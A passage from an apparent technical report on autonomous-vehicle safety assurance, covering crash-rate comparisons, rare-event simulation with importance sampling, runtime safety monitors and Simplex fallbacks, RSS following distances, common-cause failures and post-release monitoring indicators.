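*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids part of this problem by comparing the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers, which requires no mileage data. This method cannot show how often either group crashes, but the results agree with an earlier Waymo study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), which found the largest reduction in crashes at intersections. In the latest Waymo data, Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. Front-to-rear collisions fell by only 48%, from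 169 to 88, and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The figures include crashes in which another driver ran into the Waymo.

### One record, many versions

The Poisson calculation assumes that the car and its use stay the same. Waymo pools the miles from every software version it has run without a driver, and correctly argues that splitting them would weaken the statistics. The pooled record is good evidence that the company's process has produced safe versions so far, but weaker evidence about the latest version. In a Waymo study of the first 7.1 million miles, the reduction in injury crashes was 80%, so the result has lasted through many updates.

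If the whole fleet ran a new version, it would take about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash, or less than a month of driving, to show that the version was better than human drivers. Showing that it was no worse than its predecessors would take another 271 million miles without such a crash. Ordinary injury crashes give an earlier warning, because the fleet should have about ten in 15 million miles and twenty would be a clear sign of trouble. A flaw can also affect many cars at once, as happened at the freeway closures in 2026, and crashes that share a cause carry less information than the same number of independent ones.

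The same doubt applies, less strongly, to new cities. Atlanta's 9 million miles are too few to prove much about serious injuries, so the safety case there depends on the city being similar to Phoenix or Los Angeles. None of these cities gets appreciable snow. Freeways are a more serious gap, because Waymo has driven few miles on them and excludes them from the comparison. Nusca (2026), in *What California regulators want from Waymo*, presents the 82% and 95% figures alongside California's decision to bar the same cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard". The decision doesn't contradict those figures, which come only from surface streets.

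### Tesla's supervised miles

Tesla publishes how far its customers drive between collisions with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) switched on, and compares this with figures for human driving. The system is Level 2, meaning a person has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment, so Tesla's result measures the person and the software together.

Suppose the software alone would crash once every 100,000 miles, and an attentive driver prevented 49 of every 50 of those crashes. The car would crash once every 5 million miles but would still be unfit to drive without the person. Better software could make the crash rate worse if drivers paid less attention as they came to trust it. IIHS lists too much trust and fatigue from monitoring as the particular risks of systems that a driver must supervise.

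Drivers also choose when to switch the system on, and may avoid using it on streets or in weather where it does badly. Differences in the age of the cars, the people who buy them and the definition of a crash also affect comparisons with the national average. The fairest comparison would be with the same owners driving the same model by hand on the same kinds of road.

Measuring safety in miles between crashes can mislead. In an example from Waymo, one system goes 1 million miles between crashes against a benchmark of 750,000, and another goes 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both go 250,000 miles farther between crashes than their benchmarks, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

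Waymo's statistics can support claims about driverless cars, at least on the streets they cover, while Tesla's supervised miles can support claims only about assisted driving. To argue for removing the driver, Tesla would need to know how often drivers prevented crashes, which means reviewing each takeover and working out what the car would have done next.

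## Finding rare failures in simulation

Developers have to simulate the seconds after a driver takes over to work out what the car would have done on its own. They also need simulation before release, when their cars have not yet driven the millions of miles that would show how rare crashes are. They use it both to find failures and to estimate how often failures happen, and it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other.

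### Searching and measuring

Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* describes a tester who controls the disturbances around a system, such as the movements of other cars. The tester may look for any sequence of disturbances that causes a failure (*falsification*), look for the most likely such sequence, or estimate the probability that any failure occurs, which is the only one of the three tasks that measures how likely the system is to fail.

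A search gives the developer a situation to fix, such as a car that steers between cones to avoid debris, but it doesn't show how common that situation is. If a search algorithm makes a car crash in 500 of 1,000 runs, the real rate could be one crash in a thousand miles or one in a billion, depending on how often such traffic occurs. A search may also find no failures because it was a poor search.

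Finding failures and certifying their probability can support each other. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a workflow in which testers find the region where failures are likely, aim their tests at it, and then certify the probability of failure.

*Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most likely failure. Engineers first used it on collision-avoidance software for aircraft. In a driving simulation, a learning algorithm controls the car's surroundings, choosing at each moment how a pedestrian moves or how much noise a sensor has. It gains points when the car crashes and loses points for every unlikely choice. If a run ends without a crash, it also loses points based on how far the car was from crashing. Over many runs it learns to cause crashes with the least unusual behaviour, so engineers don't waste time on implausible cases, such as a pedestrian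 running into the car at 40 km/h.

The most likely failure sequence can still be a tiny part of the total risk. If its probability is one in a billion, and 10,000 slightly different sequences lead to the same crash with similar probabilities, the crash happens about once in 100,000 runs.

### Importance sampling

Measuring a rare event by plain simulation takes about 100 occurrences for a relative error of 10%. An event with a probability of one in a million therefore needs about 100 million runs. *Importance sampling* reduces this number by making the event more common and then correcting for the change:

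P(failure) ≈ (1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is one of n runs of the altered simulation, and f is 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The natural probability of the run is p, and its probability in the altered simulation is q. The ratio p/q is the run's weight.

Suppose a car enters a closed freeway lane only when debris lies in the open lane and a truck hides the warning signs. Debris is present at one closure in 1,000, and a truck independently hides the signs at one in 100. When both happen, the car enters the closed lane one time in ten, so this failure occurs at one closure in a million.

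The developer changes the simulation so that every run includes both the debris and the truck. This combination is 100,000 times as common as in reality, so each run has a weight of 1/100,000. In 900 runs the car enters the lane about 90 times, and the estimate is 90 × 10^-5 / 900 = 10^-6. Its relative error is √(0.9 / (0.1 × 900)), or 10%, the same as for 100 million runs of the unaltered simulation.

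This example is ideal because every failure has the same weight, but traffic is much harder. If eight nearby cars each choose an action ten times a second, they make 800 choices in ten seconds, and the weight of the run is the product of 800 ratios. Altering every choice slightly can make the weights vary so much that a few runs dominate the estimate. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, write that existing methods do not scale to long tasks with many possible states. They propose an adaptive method whose alterations depend on the current state.

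### A confident estimate that is too low

Now suppose that police mark one in 1,000 lane closures with flares, and that the car enters one in 20 of those lanes. This adds 5 × 10^-5 to the probability of entry, raising the true total to about one in 20,000, which exceeds the safety case's limit of one in 30,000. But the altered simulation contains only debris and trucks, so its estimate is still one in a million, plus or minus 10%. More runs would reduce that margin of error without correcting the estimate.

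Importance sampling gives the right answer on average only if every failure that can happen in reality can also happen in the altered simulation. The developer cannot easily check this, because that requires knowing all the ways the car can fail. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) describes rare events as having several separate regions, each with its own most likely scenario. A method that concentrates on one region can miss the others. According to *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021), general-purpose algorithms can dangerously underestimate the probability of failure by missing regions, without any diagnostic revealing it.

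One remedy is to draw some of the runs from natural conditions. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* and point out that their sampling will eventually cover every failure, but this can take a long time. If 100 of 1,000 runs are natural, there is a 99.5% chance that none of them includes an entry at flares, and the estimate stays near one in a million. In the other 0.5% of cases, a single entry with a weight of 10 raises the estimate to about one in 100. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is correct, but the developer runs the test only once. Natural runs also do not help if the simulator has no flares.

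*Subset simulation* treats a one-in-a-million event as six successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten, so the developer doesn't have to design an altered simulation in advance. The developer runs 1,000 ordinary approaches to a closure and keeps the 100 in which the car came closest to the cones. The developer then makes small random changes to those 100 to produce 900 more runs that are at least as close, and again keeps the closest 100. After six rounds, multiplying the fractions from each round gives the probability.

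Reaching a relative error of 10% would take about 5,400 independent runs per round, or 30,000 in total. The real number is higher because new runs resemble the ones they came from. The method also needs near misses that lead towards the failure. If a software error freezes the car without warning, the runs that come closest to the cones don't help find it.

### Training the traffic to be dangerous

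*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) combined importance sampling with a trained neural network. In the simulation, the surrounding cars drive as people do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, one of them may make a dangerous move, such as cutting in, with a probability the network has learned. Because most choices stay natural, most of the 800 ratios stay at 1 and the weights remain manageable.

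Ordinary reinforcement learning fails at this task because nearly all of its training data come from uneventful driving. Dense reinforcement learning removes the moments when no crash is possible in the next second or so and joins the remaining ones together. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of all time steps. A network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data learned nothing useful.

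The team rewarded the network for reducing the error of the final crash-rate estimate, because a network rewarded only for crashes would search for them rather than estimate how often they happen. The table shows how many tests each method needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
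| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

The first row has the best support. The team ran 234 million tests in natural traffic and 3.15 million in trained traffic, where crashes were 20,000 times as common. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed. On the test tracks, a real car responded to simulated traffic. Those figures are less certain because nobody checked them by driving 21 million laps in natural traffic.

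The team's test also underestimated the crash rate when the network learned from the same altered traffic it was producing. The researchers could see this because they had natural runs for comparison. A developer whose car crashes too rarely for such a comparison might never notice the error.

### The October 2026 assessment

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, turned this work into a procedure for independent testers who have no access to a car's software. Its competency test covers known situations, like a driving exam, and a separate test uses importance sampling to estimate the crash rate over whole trips.

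For the competency test, the researchers grade each case by how hard the car would have to brake. In the cut-in scenario, for example, they measured how hard people brake in 11,701 real cut-ins, and left out trivial cases and those where nobody could avoid a collision. The car fails if it collides even once. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the procedure to Autoware, an open-source driving system, which passed 6 of 14 competencies. The table shows five of them.

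| Situation | Test cases, three runs each | Runs with a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 36 | 0% | Pass |
| Pedestrian crosses at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | Pass |
| Pedestrian crosses elsewhere | 33 | 79% | Fail |
| Oncoming vehicle strays into the lane | 51 | 71% | Fail |
| Car turns left across traffic | 91 | 2.6% | Fail |

The last failure would have been easy to miss. Only 7 of 273 runs ended in a collision, so a tester who made 20 random runs would have had about a 60% chance of seeing none.

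In the second test, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated town and crashed at a rate of 3 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The laps also revealed faults that nobody had been looking for. In one small roundabout, the car got stuck if another vehicle entered at a particular position relative to it. The Autoware team fixed this after the researchers reported it.

A crash every 330 miles is frequent enough to measure without importance sampling, since 33,000 simulated miles would produce about 100 crashes. The result therefore shows that the procedure can expose a poor driver, but it is a weak test of whether the procedure can measure a good one. The researchers also gave the software the true positions of all other road users, so the crash rate excludes crashes caused by perception errors. They could have included perception, since *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle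 Testing via Rare-event Simulation* had already applied importance sampling to a whole driving system, including its learned perception, in 2018.

The test also identifies dangerous situations using a model of human driving as a stand-in for the car. It therefore favours situations in which a person would crash, but the car may have trouble in different ones. Yang and colleagues address this mismatch by updating their stand-in with the results of each batch of tests on the real system.

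### What the scenarios cover

*Scenario coverage* is the extent to which a set of tests represents the situations a car can meet. The 14 competencies match crash types that make up 63.3% of reported crashes in one Michigan county, so more than a third are uncovered. Human crashes are also an imperfect guide to the mistakes of software, such as stopping in a roundabout because of a planning error, which people rarely do.

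Feng and colleagues refer to a model with six layers: road geometry, road furniture and rules, temporary changes, moving objects, environmental conditions such as weather, and digital information. They varied only road geometry and moving objects. A closed freeway lane is a temporary change, so even a very precise crash rate from their simulation would provide no evidence about lane closures.

Testers can try only some of the possible speeds and distances in a scenario, so they have to make assumptions about the rest. Liu and colleagues assume that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones, and they treat a narrower range of cases as similar when the tested case is hard. Their 95% confidence figure depends on this assumption.

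Most test methods assume that an autopilot that passes a hard test also passes easier ones, and that an autopilot that completes a manoeuvre would also complete it if it started partway through. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-source autopilots for these two properties in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, and most lacked them. A pass was therefore weaker evidence about neighbouring cases than testers assume. The result may not carry over to commercial systems, but a developer can check with little extra effort by testing some easy cases near each hard one that the car has passed.

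### Counting only avoidable crashes

A search algorithm can always cause a crash by steering a truck into the car from two metres away. Li and colleagues call it a *false rejection* when a car fails a test that no car could pass.

In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) count a simulated crash against the tested car only if a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. To check this, they replay each crash with a simulated driver in place of the car, using a driver model from the UN regulation on automated lane keeping. The search algorithm also learns to prefer crashes that this model would have avoided.

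On recorded city traffic, 88.7% of the crashes the generator produced were avoidable by this standard, about twice the share for the best competing generator. More than half of the crashes from the other generators were therefore unavoidable, which makes them poor evidence of a fault in the car.

The result depends on the reference driver. A Japanese model would have avoided 79.7% of the same crashes and a third model 97.1%. All three would have avoided the same 73.8%. The main figure fell to 57.5% in German roundabouts. Part of the drop may be because the reference driver brakes but does not steer, and many conflicts there come from the side.

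This filter suits a search because it directs engineers to faults they can fix, but it is risky when measuring a crash rate. Human crash statistics include unavoidable crashes, so removing them only from the car's record would make the car look safer by comparison. A car can also help cause a crash that later becomes unavoidable. Liu and colleagues give the example of lingering in another vehicle's blind spot, which makes a sudden cut-in more likely. If the replay begins at the cut-in, the reference driver crashes too, and the filter discards a crash that the car helped cause. Testers should therefore estimate the rate from all crashes and use the filter to decide which ones to investigate first.

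### Why anyone should believe the simulator

More runs reduce the statistical error but not the simulator's errors, which matter most in the situations that importance sampling oversamples. Suppose a simulated car at 30 mph brakes at 6 m/s² on a wet road and stops just short of a child. If the real car can brake at only 5 m/s², it needs another three metres and hits the child at about 12 mph. In ordinary driving, when the car brakes gently, the same error would go unnoticed.

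Developers can check the physics by repeating the same manoeuvre on a test track and in simulation, then comparing stopping distances, sensor readings and the car's decisions. Checking the simulated traffic is harder. Liu and colleagues adjusted how often their simulated human drivers make mistakes until the crashes resembled real ones. These drivers then had 2.93 crashes per million miles, against 3.00 in five years of Michigan records, but the adjustment makes the match weaker evidence that the simulation is realistic. The researchers had no real data on traffic density, speeds or waiting times to compare with the simulation.

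A stronger check would be to tune the simulator to one city and then use it to predict crashes in another. Track tests are no substitute for this check if they use the same simulated traffic. Liu and colleagues put Autoware in a real car on a track, but they surrounded it with virtual vehicles and again gave the software those vehicles' true positions, so the test mainly checked how the real car steers and brakes.

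A simulator can also be accurate enough for some claims but not others. For the closed lane, a developer might state that the simulator is valid on dry freeways at 25 to 65 mph, for closures with cones and signs, and that nobody has compared it with reality in heavy rain, with flares or with workers on foot. The safety case could then use the results only for the validated conditions.

The UN's vehicle regulators have considered making such statements compulsory. A proposal of 10 June 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would amend the draft rules on automated driving to require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. A *toolchain* is the set of linked programs that produces the result, such as the traffic model, the sensor model and the software that scores each run. An assessor could check this documentation, but the proposal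 does not set a required level of accuracy.

### Simulators that are themselves learned

In older simulators, such as the one used for SMIRK, engineers build roads and vehicles by hand. Newer ones use neural networks to generate camera images or traffic from recorded driving. Some are *world models*, which predict how a scene will change as the car acts. Liu and colleagues see these as a way to test end-to-end models, which need realistic images rather than a list of object positions. They could also produce flares, odd clothing and half-finished roadworks without anyone modelling each object.

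*Evaluation as Evolution* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a generative model of traffic to search for collisions. The method steers a few vehicles towards a collision and penalises movements that depart too far from what the model learned from real traffic. It found 9% more collisions than the best earlier method on one dataset and up to 21% more on another. Retraining the driving system on these situations made it more robust, but they then no longer count as independent tests, so a developer needs new ones for the safety case.

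A generated simulator is itself a learned component, so it can make errors. It can make a pedestrian vanish behind a van or move a cone between frames, so a car may fail for a reason that does not exist on the road. It can also make the test too easy, for example by drawing every flare as a bright, clean light. If the simulator and the car learned from the same recordings, both may lack the same rare situations, and the test will then make the car look safer than it is.

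Generative models are less reliable for estimating crash rates than for finding crashes. An engineer can watch a generated crash and judge whether it is plausible, but importance sampling also needs the probability of each run in real driving. The model estimates this probability from training data that contain few or no examples of the rarest events. If the estimate is off by a factor of ten, so is the run's contribution to the crash rate.

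Developers can test a generated simulator by recreating real drives and checking whether the car detects the same objects and brakes at the same moments as it did on the road. Recorded drives are mostly uneventful, so this barely tests the simulator on rare situations. Developers could also stage some on a track, such as a lane closed with flares at night, and check whether the car reacts the same way to the real scene and the generated one.

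## Limiting the learned component while it runs

Testing and simulation can make rare failures less likely but cannot rule them out, so developers also limit the harm a learned component can do when it fails. They usually do this with the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor can hand control to a simpler, proven controller. The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered it, and engineers first used it to test new controllers safely on critical systems.

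### Switching in time to recover

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety in Deep-Learning-Powered Autonomous Systems* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) applies the architecture to a rod that a motorised arm has to keep balanced upright. A small neural network normally drives the motor. A simple formula from control theory can also balance the rod, but only if the rod has not already tipped too far. The team therefore estimated the set of positions and speeds from which the formula can bring the rod back. They expressed it as an instability index, which is 0 when the rod is upright and still and 1 at the edge of the set.

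1. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor calculates the index and checks that the network's latest command arrived on time.
2. While the index is below 1, the network's command goes to the motor.
3. If the index reaches 1 or the command is late, the simple controller takes over.
4. The network regains control only when the index falls below 0.1, which keeps the two controllers from alternating rapidly.

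One wrong command could still move the rod from inside the set to a point beyond recovery before the next check. The monitor should therefore test the predicted next state as well as the current one. Nesti and colleagues left this prediction out because computing time was limited and because their estimated set is smaller than the true one. The problem never occurred in their experiments, but a safety case would need the prediction.

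*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a developer has to prove. Every command the monitor accepts must be safe. From every state in the recoverable set, the simple controller must have an action that keeps the system in the set, and the system must start there. The sensors and brakes must also work as assumed. The developer doesn't have to prove anything about the network itself, and so can retrain it without redoing the proof.

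The guarantee covers only the hazard that the monitor checks. A monitor that prevents collisions with obstacles does not keep a car out of an empty closed lane. The network must also perform well, because a poor one would trigger the fallback so often that the system would be useless.

The recoverable set also restricts a good network, because the monitor must intervene whenever the system leaves the set, even if the network's plan was sensible. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for mobile robots by providing several safe controllers and switching between them depending on the situation.

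Monitoring a car is harder than monitoring the pendulum because the monitor has to find obstacles as well as measure angles. Perception Simplex, the design that Bansal and colleagues extend, uses a conventional lidar algorithm whose limits engineers can calculate. At a given distance, the algorithm is certain to detect any obstacle above a certain height. These limits determine the maximum speed from which the car can stop in time. If the network misses an obstacle that the algorithm detects, the safety layer stops the car. The proof assumes that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a pedestrian who steps off the kerb.

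### A rule for following distance

In moving traffic, a safety rule also needs assumptions about what other drivers will do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed such a set of rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The three worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. RSS turns the legal duty of care into mathematics, starting with the rule that a car must not hit another from behind. The minimum distance to the car ahead is

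d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's reaction time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates by at most a while reacting and then brakes by at least b_r, while the front car brakes by at most b_f.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (67 mph), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and acceleration of at most 3 m/s², and that the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s².

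- While reacting, the rear car covers 15 + 0.4 = 15.4 metres and reaches 31.5 m/s.
- It then needs 31.5² / 8 = 124.0 metres to stop.
- The front car stops in 30² / 16 = 56.3 metres.
- The minimum distance is 15.4 + 124.0 − 56.3, or about 83 metres.

| Rear car brakes by at least | Front car brakes by at most | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 83 m |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 42 m |
| 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 94 m |
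| 4 m/s² | no limit | 139 m |

Assuming better brakes on the rear car halves the required following distance. Developers have an incentive to choose optimistic values because other drivers will move into an 83-metre gap on a busy freeway. But if the front car brakes at 10 m/s² when the developer assumed 8, and the rear car was accelerating as hard as the rule allows, the rear car hits it at about 9.5 m/s (21 mph). Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should help set these values.

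When the gap becomes too short, the car must brake by at least b_r once its reaction time has passed, until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the one in front, provided the assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a formal verification of the model, including cases where two cars drive towards each other.

The proof assumes that the measured speeds and distances are correct. If the front car is travelling at 28 m/s and the sensors measure 30, the calculated minimum distance is 7 metres too short. The rule also concerns who causes a crash, so a car that always follows it can still be hit from behind. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the model, adds that the required responses can be harsh, which makes the ride less comfortable and uses more fuel.

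*Control barrier functions* allow gentler corrections. Such a function, h, is positive when the system is safe and zero at the limit. For a car, h could be the gap to the car ahead minus the RSS minimum. A *safety filter* then requires at every moment that dh/dt ≥ −αh, where engineers choose the constant α. With α = 0.5 per second, a surplus of 10 metres may shrink by at most 5 metres per second and a surplus of 2 metres by at most 1, so h can approach zero but not cross it. The filter applies the command closest to the network's proposal that satisfies this condition, so a slightly unsafe proposal needs only a slight correction. Engineers need an accurate model of how the car moves and must define h so that the brakes can always satisfy the condition. Jäger and colleagues also point out that filters can *chatter*, switching rapidly between corrections. The same method can filter a learned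 controller's commands to a power grid.

### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

These rules depend on correct perception, so developers also monitor whether the perception network is likely to be wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of monitor on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first used the aircraft's position and angle to check whether it was inside the operating domain. The second compared properties such as brightness with those of the training images to detect unfamiliar images. The third checked whether the network's internal signals lay within the ranges seen during correct detections.

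The team tested them on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. The last column follows from the published results.

| Monitor | Errors caught, share of all images | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Error rate in accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar images | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
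| Network behaviour | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught nearly half the errors, but they also wrongly rejected 31% of all images. The network was wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have left the error rate at 20.2%, so the monitors did only slightly better than chance. Dario and colleagues conclude that rejection rates like these are still too high for safety-critical use.

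The monitor for unfamiliar images did much better on deliberately corrupted images. With heavy noise, the network failed on 82% of images and the monitor rejected all of them. With light noise, the network was still right on 68% of images, but the monitor rejected nearly all of those too. Under moderate frosted blur, the network failed on 39% of images and the monitor caught less than a sixth of the failures. Unfamiliar images only partly overlap with the images on which the network fails.

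Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a monitor to predict directly whether a detector had missed someone in an image. The monitor compares the detector's internal signals with those of a large general-purpose vision model and treats disagreement as a warning. The researchers set it to reject 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone. In the images it accepted, the detector found 84.5% of people, compared with 64.3% without a monitor. With each of three standard methods for spotting unfamiliar images instead, the detector found only about 65%.

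On images with rain, snow or fog, the improvement was much smaller, from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across six sets of unusual images, including cartoons and bad weather, the monitor raised the average from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for unfamiliar images as well, which does not match these results. The monitor also has to run the second model on each image it checks, and the researchers have not measured the delay this adds.

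Even a 5% false-alarm rate is far too high for a car that stops at every alarm. A monitor that checks once a second makes 3.6 million checks in 1,000 hours. To cause at most one false stop in that time, its false-alarm rate must be no higher than one in 3.6 million checks. Developers can require several alarms in a row before the car reacts, but this delays the reaction to real failures. They can also have the car first slow down and leave a larger gap, then stop only if the alarm persists. A false alarm is less disruptive when the car only slows down, so the monitor can be more sensitive.

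### When one cause defeats both

Suppose a controller fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and its monitor misses 1% of these failures. If the two fail independently, the rate of unprotected failures is

10^-4 × 0.01 = 10^-6 per hour

Now suppose that 5% of the controller's failures have a cause that also blinds the monitor, such as heavy spray that degrades both camera and lidar. The monitor still misses 1% of the rest, so the rate is

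10^-4 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 6 × 10^-6 per hour

This is six times as high. Improving the monitor so that it misses only 0.1% of the other failures would lower the rate to 5.1 × 10^-6. Halving the share of common causes would lower it to 3.5 × 10^-6, so the developer should work on common causes first.

The 5% is as hard to measure as the conditional miss rates of several sensors. A fleet needs a million hours to collect 100 failures, and if five of those also blinded the monitor, the true share could be between about 2% and 11%. A developer therefore has to look for common causes by analysis and by degrading the sensors in tests.

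Engineers once hoped to avoid the problem by having separate teams write their own versions of a program and letting the versions vote. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this approach in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, then ran every program on the same million random inputs.

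The programs were good individually, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, when independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The programmers made similar mistakes in the hard parts of the problem. For example, more than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson concluded that several versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that they are useless.

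Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. With independent failures, the average would have been below one. Redundancy is therefore useful, but a developer who assumes independence and multiplies the failure rates can overstate its benefit by a factor of hundreds.

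The better approach is to make the monitor differ from the controller in ways that address known causes of failure. Nesti and colleagues also built a small rover whose monitor uses only lidar, while the learned component uses the camera. The monitor and the network run in separate virtual machines, so a cyberattack on one should not reach the other. The monitor was still not fully independent, because its protection at the rover's sides relied on a speed limit in the network it was supposed to check. The team kept the safety zones there small, partly to avoid false stops in a narrow corridor and partly because the network normally commands no more than 1 m/s.

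Perception Simplex brakes for obstacles in neighbouring lanes because its safety layer does not know where the lanes are. Bansal and colleagues propose a design that lets the safety layer use the network's lane detection, but not any output that feeds into the obstacle detector, because a fault in such an output could mislead both layers. They treat lane detection as independent of obstacle detection, which is questionable in their test system because one network produces both outputs and the same glare could spoil both. They calculate that if both outputs are wrong, the new design can be riskier than Perception Simplex, but no riskier than having no safety layer.

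### What happens after the switch

The rod has a safe position to return to, and the rover can stop in its corridor until a person lets it continue. A car on a freeway has no equally safe state. A driver approaching at 65 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 114 metres to stop. On a bend or in fog, that driver may see a stationary car too late. A car that stops in its lane can also block a fire engine, or come to rest on a railway crossing or in rising water. Perception Simplex's full stop prevents a collision with the obstacle ahead, but its proof does not cover a collision from behind.

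Pulling onto the hard shoulder is usually safer than stopping in the lane, but the car must detect the shoulder, change lanes and steer, possibly with the equipment that has just failed. A developer therefore needs several fallbacks. A car that has lost one camera might drive slowly to the next exit, while one that has lost most of its perception may have to brake gently in its lane with its hazard lights on. The safety case needs evidence for each fallback and for how the car chooses between them.

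Once the car has stopped or slowed down, a person in a control centre may be able to help. In *remote assistance*, this person gives the car information or advice, but the car still drives itself. In *remote driving*, the person steers and brakes over the network, so safety constantly depends on the connection.

A remote assistant can tell the car that an object on the road is a harmless plastic bag, interpret a police officer's gestures, suggest a way around a parked lorry or send a crew. But an assistant who needs ten seconds to understand the scene cannot prevent a crash, because a car at 65 mph travels 290 metres in that time. The assistant sees only what the sensors transmit, and can do nothing if the connection fails. Assistants also make mistakes, such as approving a path between traffic cones.

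The car should therefore check the assistant's suggestions against its own safety rules. However, someone has to be able to overrule the monitor when it stops the car by mistake. A sensible compromise would let the assistant dismiss an alarm about an unfamiliar scene, but only at low speed and without disabling the monitor that prevents collisions.

A common cause can also make many cars need remote assistance at once. Suppose each of 1,000 cars asks for help once every five hours and each request takes three minutes. Ten assistants would be busy on average, so a staff of 20 would normally be enough. But if a power cut darkens the traffic lights and every car asks for help at once, the same 20 people would need two and a half hours to answer them all. Power cuts have already stranded robotaxis in the street. For such events, the car needs a fallback that does not depend on a person, such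 as treating a dark traffic light as a stop sign.

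## Monitoring after release: what driverless cars showed from 2023 to 2026

A developer can plan for dark traffic lights before release, but can only confirm that the plan works once the cars are on the road. In-service monitoring compares the safety case with what the cars do. The developer chooses indicators tied to particular claims in the safety case, collects reports of incidents and near misses, and decides when they have refuted a claim. It then restricts the cars, repairs the fault and has to prove that the repair works. Between 2023 and 2026, driverless car developers had publicly known problems at most of these steps.

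### Choosing indicators

Safety performance indicators can be *lagging*, recording harm such as crashes, or *leading*, recording precursors such as near misses. A developer could track the following indicators for the closed-lane claim.

| Claim | Indicator | Where the data come from |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises a closure at least 250 metres ahead | Share of closures recognised later than that | Driving logs matched with road-authority permits |
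| The planner leaves the lane or stops in time | Lane changes that end close to the first cone | Driving logs |
| Crews mark every closure with signs and cones | Closures without them | Human review of video, reports from crews |
| The car enters at most one closure in 30,000 | Entries per closure passed | Logs matched with permits, plus police and public reports |

Suppose a fleet passes 200 freeway closures a day and recognises a closure late 50 times for every time it enters a closed lane. At the limit, it would enter a closed lane once in 150 days and recognise a closure late every three days. The developer would probably notice within weeks if late recognitions doubled from ten a month to twenty, but a doubling of entries could go unnoticed for a year. The 50-to-one ratio may change after an update, though. Earlier detection of closures would reduce late recognitions without helping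 a car that sees the cones and steers between them anyway.

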